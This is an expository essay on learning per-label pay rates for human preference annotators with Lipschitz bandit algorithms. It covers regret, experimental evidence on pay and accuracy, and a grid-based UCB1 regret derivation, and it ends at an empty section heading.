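# Learning annotator pay rates online with Lipschitz bandit algorithms

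## The pay-setting problem and how regret is measured

Learning annotator pay rates online means choosing what to pay a person for each label while still finding out how pay affects the accuracy of the labels. A company that buys human judgements in bulk usually can't tell beforehand how much an extra ten cents per label will improve quality, so it has to try different rates, check the work and adjust. Computer scientists treat this as a bandit problem. If accuracy changes smoothly with pay, Lipschitz bandit algorithms can make the adjustments, with bounds on the losses incurred while learning. Whether the tuning saves more than it costs depends on the annotators as well as the mathematics.

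### Preference labels

To produce a preference label, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers from a language model and marks the better answer. Companies use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

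The reward model gives each answer a score. It is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that if answers A and B have scores a and b, a judge prefers A with probability 1/(1 + exp(b − a)). Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and it changes the scores most on pairs where they conflict with the annotator's choice. So a wrong label on an easy pair, which the reward model would otherwise rank correctly, distorts the scores more than a wrong label on a close pair.

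RLHF is now only one part of post-training, and AI-generated labels have replaced some of the human ones. But human preference data is still expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000.

### The cost of a label

Under flat pay, a single annotator receives c dollars per label, regardless of the label's quality. A contract instead ties pay to measured quality, for example through a bonus for passing a check. At flat pay c, the annotator gives the correct label with probability p(c). The company does not know the function p, which is called the annotator's response curve.

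The company dislikes errors and it dislikes paying. To put the two on one scale it needs an exchange rate, λ (lambda), and the cost of a label is then the error probability plus λ times the pay:

f(c) = 1 − p(c) + λc

The closest formal model comes from van der Hoeven, Pike-Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Trading-Off Payments and Accuracy in Online Classification with Paid Stochastic Experts*. Their learner pays several "experts" before each yes-or-no question, combines the answers, and bears a cost equal to its mistakes plus λ times all the payments. With one expert whose answer the learner simply follows, that cost reduces to f. They call p the productivity function. (They introduce p as the probability of a correct answer and later use the same letter for the probability of an error, which can confuse a reader comparing formulas.)

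The company has to set λ based on what a wrong label costs later, in worse training or in cleaning up the dataset, and it may know this cost only roughly. It cannot learn λ from labelling data, no matter how much it collects.

A running example will make the quantities concrete. Let pay range from $0 to $1, let λ = 0.3, and let the response curve be

p(c) = 0.6 + 0.3(1 − exp(−3c))

With λ = 0.3, a dollar of pay counts as much as 0.3 of an error, so one error counts as much as about $3.33 of pay. An unpaid annotator is right 60% of the time. Accuracy rises with pay, with diminishing returns, and never exceeds 90%. These numbers are invented, and only experiments on paid labelling can show whether real annotators respond this way.

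To find the best pay, substitute the curve into the cost and differentiate:

f(c) = 0.1 + 0.3 exp(−3c) + 0.3c

f′(c) = −0.9 exp(−3c) + 0.3

The derivative is zero when exp(−3c) = 1/3, which gives c = ln(3)/3, or about $0.37. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this point is the minimum. Accuracy there is 0.9 − 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.80, and the cost is 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.366 = 0.310. At this pay, one more cent raises accuracy by 0.003, which is worth one cent. Each extra cent raises accuracy by less as pay increases, so the gain is worth more than a cent below this pay and less than a cent above it.

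| Pay per label | Accuracy | Cost f(c) | Loss per label against the best pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | $0.30 |
| $0.25 | 0.758 | 0.317 | $0.02 |
| $0.37 (best) | 0.800 | 0.310 | none |
| $0.50 | 0.833 | 0.317 | $0.02 |
| $0.75 | 0.868 | 0.357 | $0.16 |
| $1 | 0.885 | 0.415 | $0.35 |

The cost changes very little near its minimum. Paying $0.25 or $0.50 raises the cost per label only about two cents above the minimum, while paying $1 raises it 35 cents, even though that rate buys the most accurate labels in the table.

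The best pay also depends heavily on λ. For this curve it is ln(0.9/λ)/3 whenever that number lies between 0 and 1. The company should pay nothing if an error costs less than about $1.11, the full dollar if it costs more than about $22, and an intermediate rate if the cost is between those values. Van der Hoeven and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and 0.001 in their simulations, which makes an error cost a hundred or a thousand times the maximum payment. At either setting, a single annotator with this curve should get the maximum.

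### Pay levels as arms

That arithmetic used the response curve, which the company does not know. It has to estimate the curve from labels, each collected at one pay rate.

The term "bandit" comes from the example of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out differently. In the basic version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm picks one option, or arm, in each of T rounds and observes a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution. In the pay-setting problem, an arm is a pay level, a round is one paid label, and the horizon T is the number of labels the company will buy. The company minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, which changes only the sign.

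The problem is hard because the company receives only bandit feedback, meaning that it observes the result only for the arm it chose. Some other economic problems provide more information. In Slivkins's example of a shop setting the price of a song, a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower price, so one sale is informative about many prices. A correct label at $0.40, however, does not show what the same annotator would have answered at $0.20. The company must therefore explore by sometimes paying a rate that does not currently look best, because it has no other way to learn about that rate.

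Pay can take any value between $0 and $1, so there are infinitely many arms and the problem is a continuum-armed bandit. *Nearly Tight Bounds for the Continuum-Armed Bandit Problem* (Kleinberg, 2004) formulates it as minimising the total cost of the chosen options, which suits pay-setting.

### The Lipschitz condition

With infinitely many arms and no further assumption, the problem is hopeless. Accuracy might be 0.95 at exactly $0.3712 and 0.6 everywhere else, and no finite number of trials could be relied on to find the spike. The usual way out is to assume that nearby pay levels give similar accuracy. The response curve satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L if, for any two pay levels c and c′,

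|p(c) − p(c′)| ≤ L|c − c′|

So L is the most that accuracy can change per dollar of pay. In the running example, the curve is steepest at zero pay, where its slope is 0.9, so L = 0.9. If the company knew that accuracy at $0.30 was 0.78, it could conclude that accuracy at $0.40 lies between 0.69 and 0.87, which is a wide range but rules out spikes.

The condition excludes jumps in accuracy, such as when an annotator answers at random below some pay rate and carefully above it. It also excludes curves that start infinitely steep, such as one that grows with the square root of pay. It does not require accuracy to rise with pay. In the standard treatment, which Slivkins follows, the algorithm is given L, but a company would have to guess it.

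The algorithms work on the cost, so the cost has to be smooth too. This follows in two lines. For any c and c′,

f(c) − f(c′) = −[p(c) − p(c′)] + λ(c − c′)

and, since the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values,

|f(c) − f(c′)| ≤ |p(c) − p(c′)| + λ|c − c′| ≤ (L + λ)|c − c′|

The cost is therefore Lipschitz with constant L + λ. Van der Hoeven and colleagues use the same constant when they restrict payments to a grid. If some grid level is within ε of the best pay, the restriction adds at most ε(L + λ) to the cost of each label.

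In the example, L + λ is 1.2, which is quite pessimistic. Accuracy rises with pay, so the slopes of the two terms partly cancel, and the true slope of the cost never exceeds 0.6 in absolute value. The bound is far looser near the minimum, where paying ten cents too much or too little adds at most 0.005 to the cost, compared with the 0.12 that the bound allows. An algorithm that relies only on the Lipschitz constant has to handle much worse cost curves than this one.

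The same theory applies when a choice involves more than one number, such as a contract with a base rate and a bonus, which is a point in a plane. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) covers any set of arms with a distance defined between them and payoffs that are Lipschitz with respect to that distance.

### Regret

Let m be the lowest value of f over the allowed range of pay, and let c_t be the pay in round t. Regret after T labels is the total cost of the pay rates the company used, minus the total cost of the best fixed rate:

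R(T) = Σ [f(c_t) − m], summed over t = 1, …, T

Each term uses the error probability at the chosen pay, regardless of whether that particular label was wrong, so a lucky run of correct answers does not reduce regret. Such a run may still mislead the company about what to pay next. Because later pay rates depend on earlier labels, R(T) is random, and theorems usually bound its expected value.

Suppose the company buys 100 labels at each of the five round pay levels in the table, from $0 to $1. It spends $250 on pay, while the same 500 labels would have cost $183 at the best rate. It should also expect about 105.5 errors instead of 100. At $3.33 an error, the trial loses about $85 compared with paying the best rate, because of extra errors at the low pay levels and extra wages at the high ones.

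The trial may still point to the wrong rate. With 100 labels at each level, chance will make $0.75 look cheaper than $0.50 about one time in five. A company that then settled on $0.75 would lose 16 cents on every later label, and its regret would grow linearly with T. A trial of fixed length always leaves some chance of this, so to avoid linear regret the company has to use more labels for exploration as the horizon grows, though a shrinking share of the total.

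Regret is sublinear when R(T)/T, the average loss per label, tends to zero. If R(T) is at most a constant times T^(2/3), which is roughly what a well-chosen grid of pay levels achieves, then the average loss is at most that constant divided by T^(1/3). Collecting a thousand times as many labels cuts this bound by a factor of ten. Total regret keeps growing, but in the long run the company does almost as well per label as if it had known the response curve from the start.

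Regret depends on the benchmark, the policy that the company's costs are compared with. A weaker benchmark makes regret smaller without reducing those costs. If the benchmark were the best of the five round pay levels, a company that always paid $0.25 would have no regret, though it would still lose two cents a label compared with paying $0.37. Van der Hoeven and colleagues show the same effect in their bound, where the error from using a grid disappears when the benchmark is also restricted to the grid.

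Nor is the best fixed pay the same thing as what the company pays today. If the current rate is s, then tuning saves, compared with leaving the rate alone,

T[f(s) − m] − R(T)

so it is worthwhile exactly when the average regret per label is smaller than the loss per label at the current rate. Suppose, generously, that the $85 trial revealed the exact best pay. A company that had been paying $1 would come out ahead before the trial was over, since 500 labels at $1 lose $175. A company that had been paying $0.50 would need about 3,600 labels, counting those in the trial, just to break even.

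### What the model idealises

The calculations so far rest on three assumptions about annotators and their labels, and each of them is doubtful for preference data.

The model of van der Hoeven and colleagues assumes that the company sees the true label at the end of every round. A company that had the correct answer to every comparison would have no reason to buy labels. In practice, a company can check only some labels against a reference label, which may be an expert's answer, the known answer to a question, or the annotator's own answer to a repeated question. These checks cost money, which f does not include. There may also be no true label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree. Lambert adds that the chosen answer is often merely better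 than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong.

The basic bandit model assumes that the response curve stays fixed, so a given arm has the same distribution of results in round 10,000 as in round 1. But people get tired, and they get better with practice. Lambert points out that preferences can also shift when someone labels many examples in a row, although reward models treat the examples as independent. If the curve moves, old labels become misleading evidence about current accuracy, and the best fixed pay may no longer be a sensible benchmark.

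The model assumes that annotators do not act strategically and that their accuracy depends only on their current pay. An annotator who noticed that careless work at a low rate led to a higher rate the following week would have a reason to be careless. The company would then be estimating a pay-accuracy curve that its own algorithm had helped change. Van der Hoeven and colleagues leave strategic experts to future work.

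## What experiments show about pay and label accuracy

Real workers' accuracy responds to pay less predictably than in the running example, where it rises smoothly from 60% towards 90% as pay goes up. In experiments, higher pay made people better at proofreading and comparing images, but bonuses made no detectable difference to audio transcription. In one well-known study, students who earned a tiny sum per correct answer did worse than students who earned nothing extra. Most of the evidence comes from short online tasks, and none of these experiments involved people comparing answers from a language model.

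### Acceptance, effort and ability

Pay can change accuracy by changing who accepts the work, since a higher rate attracts people who would have ignored a lower one. It can also change how hard each person tries. People's abilities limit both effects. For example, someone who can't tell which of two proofs is wrong still won't be able to if they are paid ten cents more.

Because the response curve describes a single annotator, an algorithm that tunes that person's pay works mainly through effort and the decision to continue or stop. Comparing results from the same task posted at two rates would not isolate effort. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that most workers would choose the better-paid version. The two groups might then differ in ability as well as pay. In some experiments, Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning pay at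 random after people had accepted the task. In another, they first recruited a pool of workers and then showed each person only one offer.

### Experiments that found little effect

Much of the research used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where requesters post small tasks and can refuse to pay for work they consider poor. Mason and Watts (2009) paid workers a fixed amount per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked. According to Yin, Chen and Sun's summary in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013), higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) found similar results.

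Yin and colleagues do not find this surprising. A worker paid a fixed rate per task earns more by doing barely acceptable work quickly than by taking care. Flat pay per label creates the same incentive, and a higher rate could strengthen it, since each extra minute of care then means more lost earnings. When workers choose how much to do, a higher rate can also change who produces most of the data, so a design like this does not isolate the effect of pay on effort.

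Mason and Watts also asked workers afterwards what the task should have paid. The answers were consistently higher than the actual rate, and they rose with it. Workers seem to have used the rate they happened to get as a starting point for judging what the work was worth. If so, those on higher rates didn't feel more generously paid, which could make the curve flat even among people who care about money.

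Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes, four of which tied pay to performance. Ho and colleagues report that quality varied little between the fourteen. Of the four, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a significant difference. But the bonus was 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents, so the study doesn't show whether a larger bonus would have worked.

### Proofreading, images and transcription

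Ho and colleagues did find effects. In their first experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers each proofread an article into which the researchers had inserted 20 typos. Everyone accepted the task for $0.50. The researchers then promised some workers another dollar regardless of performance, and promised others the dollar if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. They did not mention a bonus to the control group.

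Workers with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 more typos on average than the control group (p = 0.036, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 4% of the time). Workers offered the conditional dollar also found 1.3 more (p = 0.042), but they received an average of $0.97 instead of $1.50 because not everyone earned the bonus. Each extra typo therefore cost about 77 cents with the unconditional payment and 36 cents with the conditional one. The researchers announced the bonuses only after people had accepted the task, so the gains came from effort and not from a change in who took the job.

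Ho and colleagues suggest that an unconditional extra dollar makes workers on Mechanical Turk more careful because they lose their pay if the requester rejects their work, so a bigger payment gives them more to lose. In support of this, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos when the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one. But the explanation looks incomplete, because the reported differences imply that among workers who had this promise, those given the extra dollar still found about 1.5 more typos, although they had little reason to fear rejection.

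In a follow-up with 451 workers, a five-cent bonus made little or no difference, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. On average, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus (p = 0.002). The target they had to meet to earn the bonus seemed to matter less than the size of the bonus. Workers did better than the control group when they had to find 25% (p = 0.082) or 75% (p = 0.049) of the typos that others found, but not clearly better when they had to find all of them. Workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more typos than those who had to find five, even though five is a quarter of the 20 typos. The 25% group did not know how many typos there were and may have aimed high to be safe.

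Ho and colleagues' image task is closer to preference labelling, because each answer is a choice between two options. Workers judged whether each of twenty pairs of pictures was identical or slightly different. The researchers invited 800 people from the pool they had recruited, 200 for each of four pay schemes. Workers on $1.50 got more pairs right than workers on $0.50 (p = 0.030), and those on $0.50 plus a $1 bonus for getting 80% right did best (p < 0.005). Workers knew their pay before accepting, so differences in who accepted could have affected the results, but the numbers who finished did not differ significantly.

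A dollar bonus did little for transcription accuracy. With handwritten text, the control group was already 95.2% accurate, which left almost no room for improvement. With recordings of speakers with heavy accents, the control group got only 75.4% of the words right, yet none of three bonus schemes made a significant difference among 400 workers. The workers probably could not make out the remaining words even when they tried harder.

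Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, and in the image task with 0.17 more correct pairs. In the transcription tasks, time and quality had no significant relationship. These are correlations, and conscientious people may be both slower and better. Still, they suggest that before running a bandit algorithm, a company could collect labels at a single pay rate, record how long each one took, and check whether the slower labels are better. If they are not, the relationship between pay and quality may not be worth learning.

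The same idea helps explain why some earlier studies found no effect. Some of them used easy tasks, on which people did well even at low pay. Others gave extra instructions, from which workers may have learned how much care was enough.

### Small payments against none

In the experiments described so far, more pay either helped or had no effect. In *Pay Enough*, a working paper published as an article in 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) found a case where it seemed to hurt. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a quiz of 50 questions, mostly on reasoning and computation. Everyone received 60 shekels for attending, plus a bonus of 0, 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer, depending on their group.

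The average scores were 28.4 with no bonus, 23.1 at 0.1 shekels, 34.7 at 1 shekel and 34.1 at 3 shekels. The researchers argue that mentioning money at all changes how people see the task. In their account, students offered no bonus worked because the experimenter had asked them to, while those offered one weighed the money against the effort, and 0.1 shekels (about three US cents) wasn't enough. This would mean that performance jumps at a bonus of zero rather than changing gradually as the bonus shrinks.

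Other students had to decide whether to offer someone else the 0.1-shekel bonus at their own expense, knowing that they would profit from that person's correct answers, and 87% chose to pay it. Managers who set pay by intuition might well make the same mistake.

The evidence for the dip is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference between no bonus and 0.1 shekels has a p-value of 0.0875, and much of that difference comes from students who apparently gave up. Eight students scored zero with the small bonus, compared with four with no bonus. When everyone with fewer than 16 correct answers is left out, the averages are 33.1 with no bonus and 30.7 with the small one, and the difference is no longer significant. Some later experiments of this kind found no dip. But the same researchers found a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which pairs of teenagers collected money for charity.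 Pairs collected an average of 239 shekels with no reward, 154 when they received an amount equal to 1% of what they collected, and 219 at 10%.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suspect that students chose either to try or not to try, and that money worked by moving them between the two. If so, an individual's response curve would be a step, even if the group average looks gradual.

Differences between people were large too. Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the quiz scores in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*. The largest difference in median score between any two pay groups was 13 correct answers. Within the 1-shekel group, the interquartile range was also 13, and the best and worst students were more than 30 correct answers apart. They attribute the differences between students mostly to ability, though the data can't rule out that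 some students tried harder than others for the same pay.

Large differences in ability are a reason to choose annotators carefully, but they don't by themselves justify paying annotators different rates. If one annotator's accuracy curve lies 20 percentage points above another's at every pay level, the two curves have the same slope everywhere, and the best pay is the same for both. Individual pay rates help only if annotators differ in how much their accuracy changes with pay, and the quiz can't show whether they do because each student saw only one rate.

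### Raises and cuts

To learn how a person responds to pay, a company has to change that person's pay. Yin and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving each worker two tasks of the same kind, for one cent per task plus a bonus for reaching a target. The task was clicking alternating buttons for three minutes in one experiment and finding five differences between two pictures in the other. The bonuses were 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents, and the final data included 100 workers for each of the ten combinations tested.

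When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size had no detectable effect on the number of clicks or differences found, even though the largest bonus was eight times the smallest. Ho and colleagues suggest that four cents, already four times the base payment, may have been enough to get everyone's full effort. Yin and colleagues could not test this because their experiment had no group that worked without a bonus.

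Changing the bonus did have an effect. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 clicks relative to workers who stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents lost 64 clicks relative to those who stayed at 32, and in the picture task they lost 0.76 of a difference out of five. In a regression that included the worker's first score and the change in bonus, the level of the second bonus had no significant effect. (The researchers left out workers who could not say afterwards whether their bonus had changed, about a fifth of the total, so these results describe people who noticed.)

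This is a problem for a bandit algorithm, which learns by changing pay. In the pay-setting model, accuracy depends on the current rate, but these workers' performance depended on how the current rate compared with the previous one. If a company kept switching such workers between 4 and 32 cents, it would see good work after every raise and poor work after every cut, and would conclude that 32 cents buys better labels. If it then settled on 32 cents, it might get no better work than it would have at a steady 4 cents. Whether that happens depends on how long the effect of a raise lasts, which the two-task experiment can't show.

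The results on surprise raises are mixed. Gilchrist and colleagues hired people on oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs, at $3 an hour and then raised their pay to $4. According to Ho and colleagues, these workers did better than people who had expected $3 or $4 from the start. But in Ho and colleagues' own image task, a surprise dollar worked no better than one announced in advance. The oDesk jobs lasted about three hours and the image task about nine minutes, which may explain the difference.

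### Is the response curve Lipschitz?

These results can be used to check the Lipschitz constant L roughly against data. L must be at least the difference in accuracy between two pay levels, divided by the difference in pay. The table gives this lower bound. The calculation treats each typo or quiz question as one label, spreads the flat pay for proofreading over the 20 typos, and converts shekels at 3.5 to the dollar, the rate that Rydval and Ortmann give.

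| Comparison | Change in pay per label | Change in accuracy | Average slope per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, flat pay of $0.50 to $1.50 | +$0.05 | +6.5 points | 1.3 |
| Quiz, no bonus to 0.1 shekels | +$0.03 | −11 points | −3.7 |
| Quiz, 0.1 to 1 shekel | +$0.26 | +23 points | 0.9 |
| Quiz, 1 to 3 shekels | +$0.57 | −1 point | −0.02 |

The curve is therefore steep in some places and flat in others. If the dip at the very start of the quiz's curve is real, L would have to be at least 3.7, about four times its value in the running example. Data like these cannot show that a guess at L is high enough, because the curve might be much steeper between two tested levels, or it might jump.

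One person's curve is likely to have jumps, because most people have a reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they will do a job. For example, an annotator might refuse to work for less than $0.30 a label and be right 80% of the time at or above that rate. The chance that an offer produces a correct label is then zero at any pay below $0.30 and 0.8 from $0.30 up, so no Lipschitz constant fits the curve.

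Averaging over many people can remove the jumps. Suppose that annotators' reservation wages are spread evenly between $0.10 and $0.60, and that everyone who accepts is right 80% of the time. At a rate c in this range, a share (c − 0.10)/0.50 of annotators accept, so an offer to a randomly chosen annotator produces a correct label with probability

0.8 × (c − 0.10)/0.50

This rises by 1.6 per dollar, so the average curve is Lipschitz with L = 1.6 even though every individual curve jumps. The smoothing fails if many people share the same reservation wage. Horton and Chilton's 2010 study of Mechanical Turk, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that many workers aim for round payment targets such as multiples of five cents. If a fifth of annotators would accept $0.25 but nothing less, the average curve jumps by 0.16 at that point.

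The Lipschitz assumption is reasonable when a company sets one rate for a large and varied crowd, because jumps in individual annotators' responses to pay average out. It is doubtful when the company sets a separate rate for each annotator.

A jump does less damage if accuracy never falls as pay rises. Raising pay from c to c′ then adds at most λ(c′ − c) to the cost of a label, so paying slightly too much costs at most the overpayment. If a company tries rates ten cents apart, up to the maximum, one of them will be less than ten cents above the best rate, and using it wastes less than ten cents per label even if the curve jumps. The loss from paying slightly too little has no such limit, because the rate may fall just below someone's reservation wage. An algorithm that uses L to rule out untried rates may also reject a good one, because poor results at $0.25 are no evidence about $0.30 if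 the curve jumps in between.

The quiz does not satisfy this condition, but if the problem arises only between no bonus and a small one, an algorithm can simply treat "no bonus" as a separate arm and assume nothing about how it compares with its neighbours. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) goes further and assumes no known link between how close two contracts are numerically and how close they are in value. The results on raises and cuts are harder to handle, because if accuracy depends on previous pay as well as current pay, no single curve p(c) exists, smooth or not.

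### Preference raters

None of the studies discussed here measured how label accuracy varies with pay when people compare language-model answers. The closest, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is a theoretical study of how a company can use contracts to get better preference labels. In its model, an annotator either judges a comparison carefully or picks an answer at random. A careful annotator won't always side with the majority, because people have different preferences. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a careful annotator chooses A with probability 0.6.

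This has a consequence for pay. Let m be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer, and let q be the probability that the annotator takes care. The annotator then agrees with the majority with probability

q × m + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + q(m − 1/2)

Suppose higher pay raises q from 0.5 to 0.8. The annotator's accuracy then rises by 13.5 percentage points on a pair where 95% of people agree, but by only 3 points on a pair that splits people 60 to 40. The response curve therefore depends on which pairs the company sends out, and it will look nearly flat if most of them split people almost evenly. That may matter less than it seems, since wrong labels harm the reward model more on easy pairs than on close ones.

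It is hard to say how much real preference raters could improve. Liu and colleagues cite work that puts noise above 20% in many preference datasets, so raters probably have more room to improve than the handwriting transcribers, who were already close to their maximum accuracy. But some of that noise may be honest disagreement, which no pay rate will remove. Liu and colleagues also blame exhaustion and lack of expertise for poor labels, and higher pay will not give raters expertise. The experiments on other tasks offer only weak guidance, but checking a long factual answer for mistakes resembles proofreading, so pay may well matter there. It may matter less when raters choose between two equally good poems, because there is less to check.

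A company could measure the average curve by hiring raters first, then randomly assigning each one a fixed rate for several weeks. This would isolate the effect of pay on effort as long as few people quit. It would not reveal any individual's curve, because each rater would work at only one rate. To measure individual curves, the company would have to vary each rater's pay and keep each new rate in place long enough for the reaction to the change to fade.

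## Testing a fixed grid of pay levels

A randomised trial of fixed pay rates collects as many labels at bad rates as at good ones. The simplest bandit algorithm for setting pay also tests a short list of rates, but it collects more labels at the better ones as evidence accumulates. Its regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can achieve a smaller exponent for every smooth response curve.

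### The algorithm

The company chooses K equally spaced pay levels from $0 to $1 and never pays anything in between. For each level, it records how many labels it has bought (n) and what share were wrong. We assume for now that it checks every label. The observed cost of a level is the share of wrong labels plus λ times the pay. The company knows the pay exactly, so only the error rate is uncertain.

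A level that has produced three good labels may just have been lucky. The algorithm allows for this with a confidence radius, which in Slivkins's version is

r = √(2 log T / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. Halving the radius takes four times as many labels. Subtracting it from the observed cost gives a confidence bound, the level's optimistic cost:

optimistic cost = share wrong + λc − r

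The company buys one label at each level, then always pays the level with the lowest optimistic cost. This is the UCB1 ("upper confidence bound") algorithm with the signs reversed, because UCB1 maximises a reward and the company is minimising a cost. A level's optimistic cost can be low because its labels have been good or because the company has bought few labels there, and either is a reason to try the level again.

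The radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The average of n independent results between 0 and 1 differs from its true mean by more than r with probability at most 2 exp(−2nr²), which for this r equals 2/T⁴. There are K levels and at most T values of n for each, so the probability that any average ever differs from its true mean by more than its radius is at most KT × 2/T⁴. This is no more than 2/T² if K is at most T.

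This radius allows for the noisiest case, an error rate near one half. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (Babaioff, Dughmi and colleagues, 2011) uses a radius that also shrinks when the rate being estimated is low. Its main term is proportional to the square root of the observed rate. That term is about a third as large at an error rate of 5% as at 50%, so a company with annotators this accurate would need roughly a tenth as many labels for the same precision.

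### The first ten rounds

In the running example with levels at $0, $0.25, $0.50, $0.75 and $1 and a horizon of 10,000 labels, the radius is about 4.29/√n. Suppose the first label at $0 is wrong and the first label at every other level is right.

| Pay | First label | Observed cost | Optimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | wrong | 1.000 | −3.29 |
| $0.25 | right | 0.075 | −4.22 |
| $0.50 | right | 0.150 | −4.14 |
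| $0.75 | right | 0.225 | −4.07 |
| $1 | right | 0.300 | −3.99 |

Real costs can't be negative, but these optimistic costs are because the company knows almost nothing yet. The lowest is at $0.25, which the company pays in round 6. If that label is wrong, half the labels at $0.25 are wrong and the observed cost is 0.575. The radius has shrunk to 3.03, so the optimistic cost rises to −2.46. The company then pays $0.50 in round 7, $0.75 in round 8 and $1 in round 9. In round 10 it returns to $0, because the one wrong label it bought there is only weak evidence against that pay level.

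The algorithm distinguishes the levels slowly. It gives each label to the level with the lowest optimistic cost, which shrinks that level's radius and raises its optimistic cost, so over a long run all five optimistic costs stay roughly equal. If every observed average matched its true value, the 10,000 labels would divide into about 770 at $0, 3,570 at $0.25, 3,550 at $0.50, 1,480 at $0.75 and 640 at $1. The company would lose an average of about 8.5 cents a label against the best pay, half what it would lose by splitting its labels equally. It would never find out whether $0.25 or $0.50 is better, but this hardly matters because the two cost almost the same.

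At the start, pay changes with almost every label, such as from $1 in round 5 to $0.25 in round 6. This is harmless if each offer goes to a different person, but with a single annotator, the reactions to raises and cuts that Yin and colleagues measured could distort every average. Slivkins also describes Successive Elimination, an algorithm that collects the same number of labels at each remaining level and drops a level once its optimistic cost is higher than another level's pessimistic cost (the observed cost plus the radius). Its regret bound is of the same order as UCB1's, and a company could run it in blocks of, say, 50 labels so that pay changes less often.

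### Deriving the regret

The company incurs one loss by restricting itself to a grid and another while it learns which grid level is best. A finer grid reduces the first loss but increases the second.

Any pay between $0 and $1 lies within 1/K of one of the K levels. The cost function is Lipschitz with constant L + λ, so the best grid level costs at most (L + λ)/K more per label than the best pay. Over the whole horizon the grid loses at most

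(L + λ)T/K

For the loss from learning, suppose that no average has strayed outside its radius. Let g be the true cost of the best grid level, and suppose the company pays c in some round. The best level's optimistic cost is at most g, and c was chosen because its optimistic cost was the lowest, so c's optimistic cost is also at most g. The true cost f(c) is at most the observed cost plus r, which is the optimistic cost plus 2r. Therefore

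f(c) − g ≤ 2r = 2√(2 log T / n)

So the company can't keep paying a bad rate for long, because after it has bought many labels at that rate, the radius is too small to offset a large loss.

The next step is to add up these losses. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, so a level that receives n labels contributes at most 4√(2 log T) × √n. Across all the levels, the sum of the √n terms is largest when each level receives T/K labels, and it then equals √(KT). Learning therefore loses at most

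4√(2KT log T)

plus the cost of the first label at each level and a negligible amount for the unlikely case in which an average strays. Ignoring constants, the total is

(L + λ)T/K + √(KT log T)

The two terms are equal when K = (L + λ)^(2/3) × (T/log T)^(1/3), and the regret is then of order

(L + λ)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3)

The best number of pay levels, K, grows slowly with the number of labels. It is only about eight times as large for ten million labels as for 10,000. If we keep the factor of 4√2 in the calculation, the best K for the running example with 10,000 labels is about six.

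As T grows, the company eventually does better with more than five levels, even though a finer grid takes longer to learn. By the inequality for f(c) − g, a level that costs Δ more than the best grid level receives at most about 8 log T/Δ² labels, so the loss from learning on a fixed grid eventually grows only as log T. But the loss from the grid itself, about two cents a label in the example, grows in proportion to T.

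Adapting to results as they arrive also improves the regret rate. Slivkins shows that testing K levels for a fixed period and then committing to the one that did best has regret of order T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3). Balancing that against T/K gives K of order T^(1/4) and regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

T^(3/4) was also the best known rate before 2004. Agrawal introduced the continuum-armed bandit in 1995. His algorithm used a small share of the rounds to sample roughly evenly spaced points and estimate the whole curve, and in the other rounds it chose the point that looked best. Kleinberg explains that this wastes effort because a rough estimate is enough for points that are clearly bad. Kleinberg's algorithm, CAB1, runs a standard bandit algorithm such as UCB1 on a grid.

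### When T or L is unknown

The company may not know how many labels, T, it will buy. This matters little for the radius, which depends only on the logarithm of T, but more for the number of levels. CAB1 uses the doubling trick. It assumes a horizon of one label, then two, then four, and so on, restarting each time with a grid suited to the new horizon. Each phase's regret bound is about 1.6 times the previous one, so the total regret is at most about 2.7 times the last phase's bound.

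Slivkins calls it impractical to forget everything after each phase. A company could instead keep using its old pay levels and their labels by halving the spacing whenever it refines the grid. The spacing needs halving only after the horizon has grown about eightfold.

If the company doesn't know L and leaves it out of the formula for K, its regret bound grows in proportion to L instead of with the cube root of L. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) reports a result by Hadiji (2019) that an algorithm can keep the T^(2/3) rate with a factor of √L without knowing L, but any improvement for some curves means doing worse on others. When L is 8, the factor is 2 for an algorithm that knows L, about 2.8 in Hadiji's result, and 8 for the grid chosen without L.

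### Why no algorithm does better in the worst case

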